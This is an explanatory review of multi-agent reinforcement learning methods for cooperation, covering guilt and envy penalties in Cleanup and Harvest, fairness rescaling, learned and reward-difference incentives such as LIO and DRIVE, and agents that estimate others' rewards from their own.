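Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy in 2018 with groups of five agents. In Cleanup, guilt worked well but envy didn't help. With guilt, two of the five agents came to do most of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which lets others pick more apples. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

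In Harvest, envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious, while guilt helped only a little. Players in these games can fine one another, which takes 1 unit of reward from the sender and 50 from the target. An envious agent can therefore close the gap in rewards by fining whoever has taken too many apples. Fining protected the apples, but each fine lowers welfare by 51, as much as the loss of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that fines used up a huge amount of the group's reward.

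They also delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. The gap between agents opens at once, long before the damage from overharvesting appears.

Later tests cast doubt on how robust the Harvest result is. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained seven inequity-averse agents in Commons Harvest with the same fines. Their average total was −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or kept fining one another. The group size, learning algorithm and penalty strengths all differed from the 2018 experiments, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a rule that raises welfare in one set-up can lead to heavy losses in a similar one.

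### When equality rewards the wrong behaviour

Penalising reward gaps works best when cooperation gives agents equal rewards. On the canal, both users earn 6 per step if both work carefully. If only one works carefully, the fast user eventually earns 7 per step and the careful user earns 2. The fast user gains 1 but is ahead by 5, so in the one-step formula any β above 0.2 makes careful work better.

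In the river example, when the upstream user works carefully, it earns 2 and the downstream user earns 4, so envy subtracts 2α from the upstream user's reward. When it works fast, it earns 3 and the downstream user earns 0 once the water is dirty, so guilt subtracts 3β. The upstream user therefore chooses careful work only if 3β − 2α exceeds 1. With Hughes and colleagues' values of α = 5 and β = 0.05, careful work is worth −8 per step to the upstream user and fast work is worth 2.85, so inequity aversion makes the conflict worse.

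Agents can also receive equal rewards when welfare is low, for example when two players both contribute nothing. In Li and colleagues' contribution game, learners with a penalty for unequal rewards reached a mean welfare of 2.164, less than the selfish learners' 2.316.

*Fairness over Equality* studies dilemmas in which the agents differ. In one example, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate, and one of them gets five extra years regardless because of a previous conviction. If that prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three, so comparing raw outcomes makes the defector look like the victim.

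The paper's remedy is to rescale each agent's running total by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. After rescaling, the defector in the example scores 1 and the cooperator 0, while two cooperators each score 0.67. The designer can also give stronger social penalties to agents whose actions have larger effects. Finally, agents can still compare themselves with everyone without seeing everyone's total at every step. They use current totals for the agents they can see and, for the rest, the most recent estimates that visible agents hold.

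One experiment used a Harvest game with ten agents, in which five received a reward of 1.5 per apple and five received 0.5. Agents could zap one another out of the game for 25 steps, but they could not fine one another.

- With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were so heavily penalised for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples.
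- With a penalty for missing a target ratio of rewards, the low-reward agents singled out the high-reward ones and zapped them, which narrowed the gap.
- With the modified versions of both rules, the two groups behaved more alike, and returns were higher.

Rescaling wouldn't solve the problem on the river, because it relies on each agent doing fairly well, by its own standards, when everyone cooperates. Careful work gives the upstream user its worst outcome and the downstream user its best, so the gap between them after rescaling is as wide as it can be.

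### Learned incentives and changing rewards

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang et al., 2020) introduced LIO, a method in which each agent learns how much reward to give the others for their actions. The agent chooses these rewards for their effect on what the others learn. A selfish agent may benefit from this, just as the downstream river user would profit from paying for careful work.

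Altmann and colleagues point out that incentives of a fixed size stop working when rewards change. They use the same prisoner's dilemma as Foerster and colleagues' LOLA tests, in which a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. In an earlier method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of fixed value. A token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile in this game. If all rewards become five times larger, the dilemma is the same, but the token must be worth at least 5. LIO can relearn its incentives, but this takes time and experience.

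Their own method, DRIVE, calculates incentives from differences in reward.

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

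Suppose one player keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector sends 0, and the cooperator, whose average is −3, replies with −3. This swaps their payoffs, so the defector's reward becomes −3 and the cooperator's becomes 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and multiplying all rewards by five doesn't change this.

The swap makes mutual cooperation the best choice for each player, but mutual cooperation does not always maximise welfare. In the earlier example, two cooperators get 60 each, while a lone defector gets 100 and the other player gets 30, so DRIVE leads to a total of 120 although 130 is possible. With more than two agents, the adjustments also may not cancel. If one defector exploits two cooperators, the difference is subtracted once from the defector's reward but added in full to each cooperator's.

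Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the prisoner's dilemma, in coin games for two and four agents, and in a 12-agent Harvest game. During training, the rewards grew steadily, shrank, rose in steps or oscillated. DRIVE's results barely changed under the first three schedules. With oscillating rewards, its results dipped when the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. LIO's results deteriorated in every game except the four-agent coin game, and MATE's deteriorated in all but one case.

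Their main results measure cooperation, such as the proportion of collected coins that match the collecting agent's colour. This proportion can be high even if agents collect few coins, so it is only indirect evidence about welfare. DRIVE also depends on honest messages, because an agent that replies with a false difference can impose penalties on agents that have done nothing wrong.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

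All of these rules except LIO use reports or records of other agents' rewards, which are often private. Mohamed and colleagues replace them with estimates. During training, each agent sees the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own observations and actions, then applies the same model to theirs, in effect estimating the reward it would have received in their place.

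These estimates then go into a social preference. For benevolent agents, this is α times the average of the others' fading totals. Since a reward stays in the fading total for many steps, it counts more than once. Over a long run, adding up the discounted totals gives

Σ_t γ^t e_j,t = (1 + γd + (γd)² + …) Σ_t γ^t r_j,t,

so benevolence is the same as an altruism level of α/(1 − γd). If γ = 0.99 and d = 0.9, this is about nine times α, which means that a small α can already put a large weight on others.

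The researchers tested the idea in three games, with eight new random seeds for each final comparison. The simplest was Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues introduced. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull a lever at the same step. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent at the open door gets 10, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull and earned 0. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

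In Clean Up with five agents, benevolent agents that saw the true rewards collected the highest total, about 1,530 apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples. The benevolent group did better on W, but the geometric mean of the returns, which ranks outcomes much as the product does, was 270 for the inequity-averse group and 70 for the benevolent group.

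The inequity-averse agents also did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to a look-ahead term, which adds an estimate of what the other agent will earn from its current position. Without this term, agents that are eating look much better off than agents that are cleaning, even though the cleaners will soon have apples to pick too. When guilt was strong, agents with true rewards and no look-ahead stopped eating.

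In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents with estimated rewards collected twice as much as selfish agents, but those with true rewards collected even more. The large fines dominated what the reward models learned, so the estimates were less accurate. Almost all the extra apples collected under true rewards went to one agent.

When agents could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves, the results depended on how they used the estimates. Benevolent agents that used them only to adjust how strongly they reinforced each action, without changing their rewards, still produced as much in Clean Up as with a full view. Inequity-averse agents that added the estimates to their rewards stopped cooperating. Their reward estimates were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead compared positions from windows that showed different parts of the map, so the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

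Most of the tests assume that every agent gets the same reward for the same event. In one exception, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents with estimated rewards collected about the same total as those with true rewards and shared it more evenly. Under both methods, the two agents that valued apples more picked about as many as the others did. Each apple that went to one of them instead of to another agent would have raised welfare by 1.

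The method needs agents that earn rewards from the same kinds of events. Both canal users earn 4 from clean water, so if each saw the other's water during training, it could learn how much reward the other loses when that water is dirty. The upstream river user never earns anything from clean water, so its reward model would assign no value to clean water downstream and would estimate the harm from fast work at 0 instead of 36.
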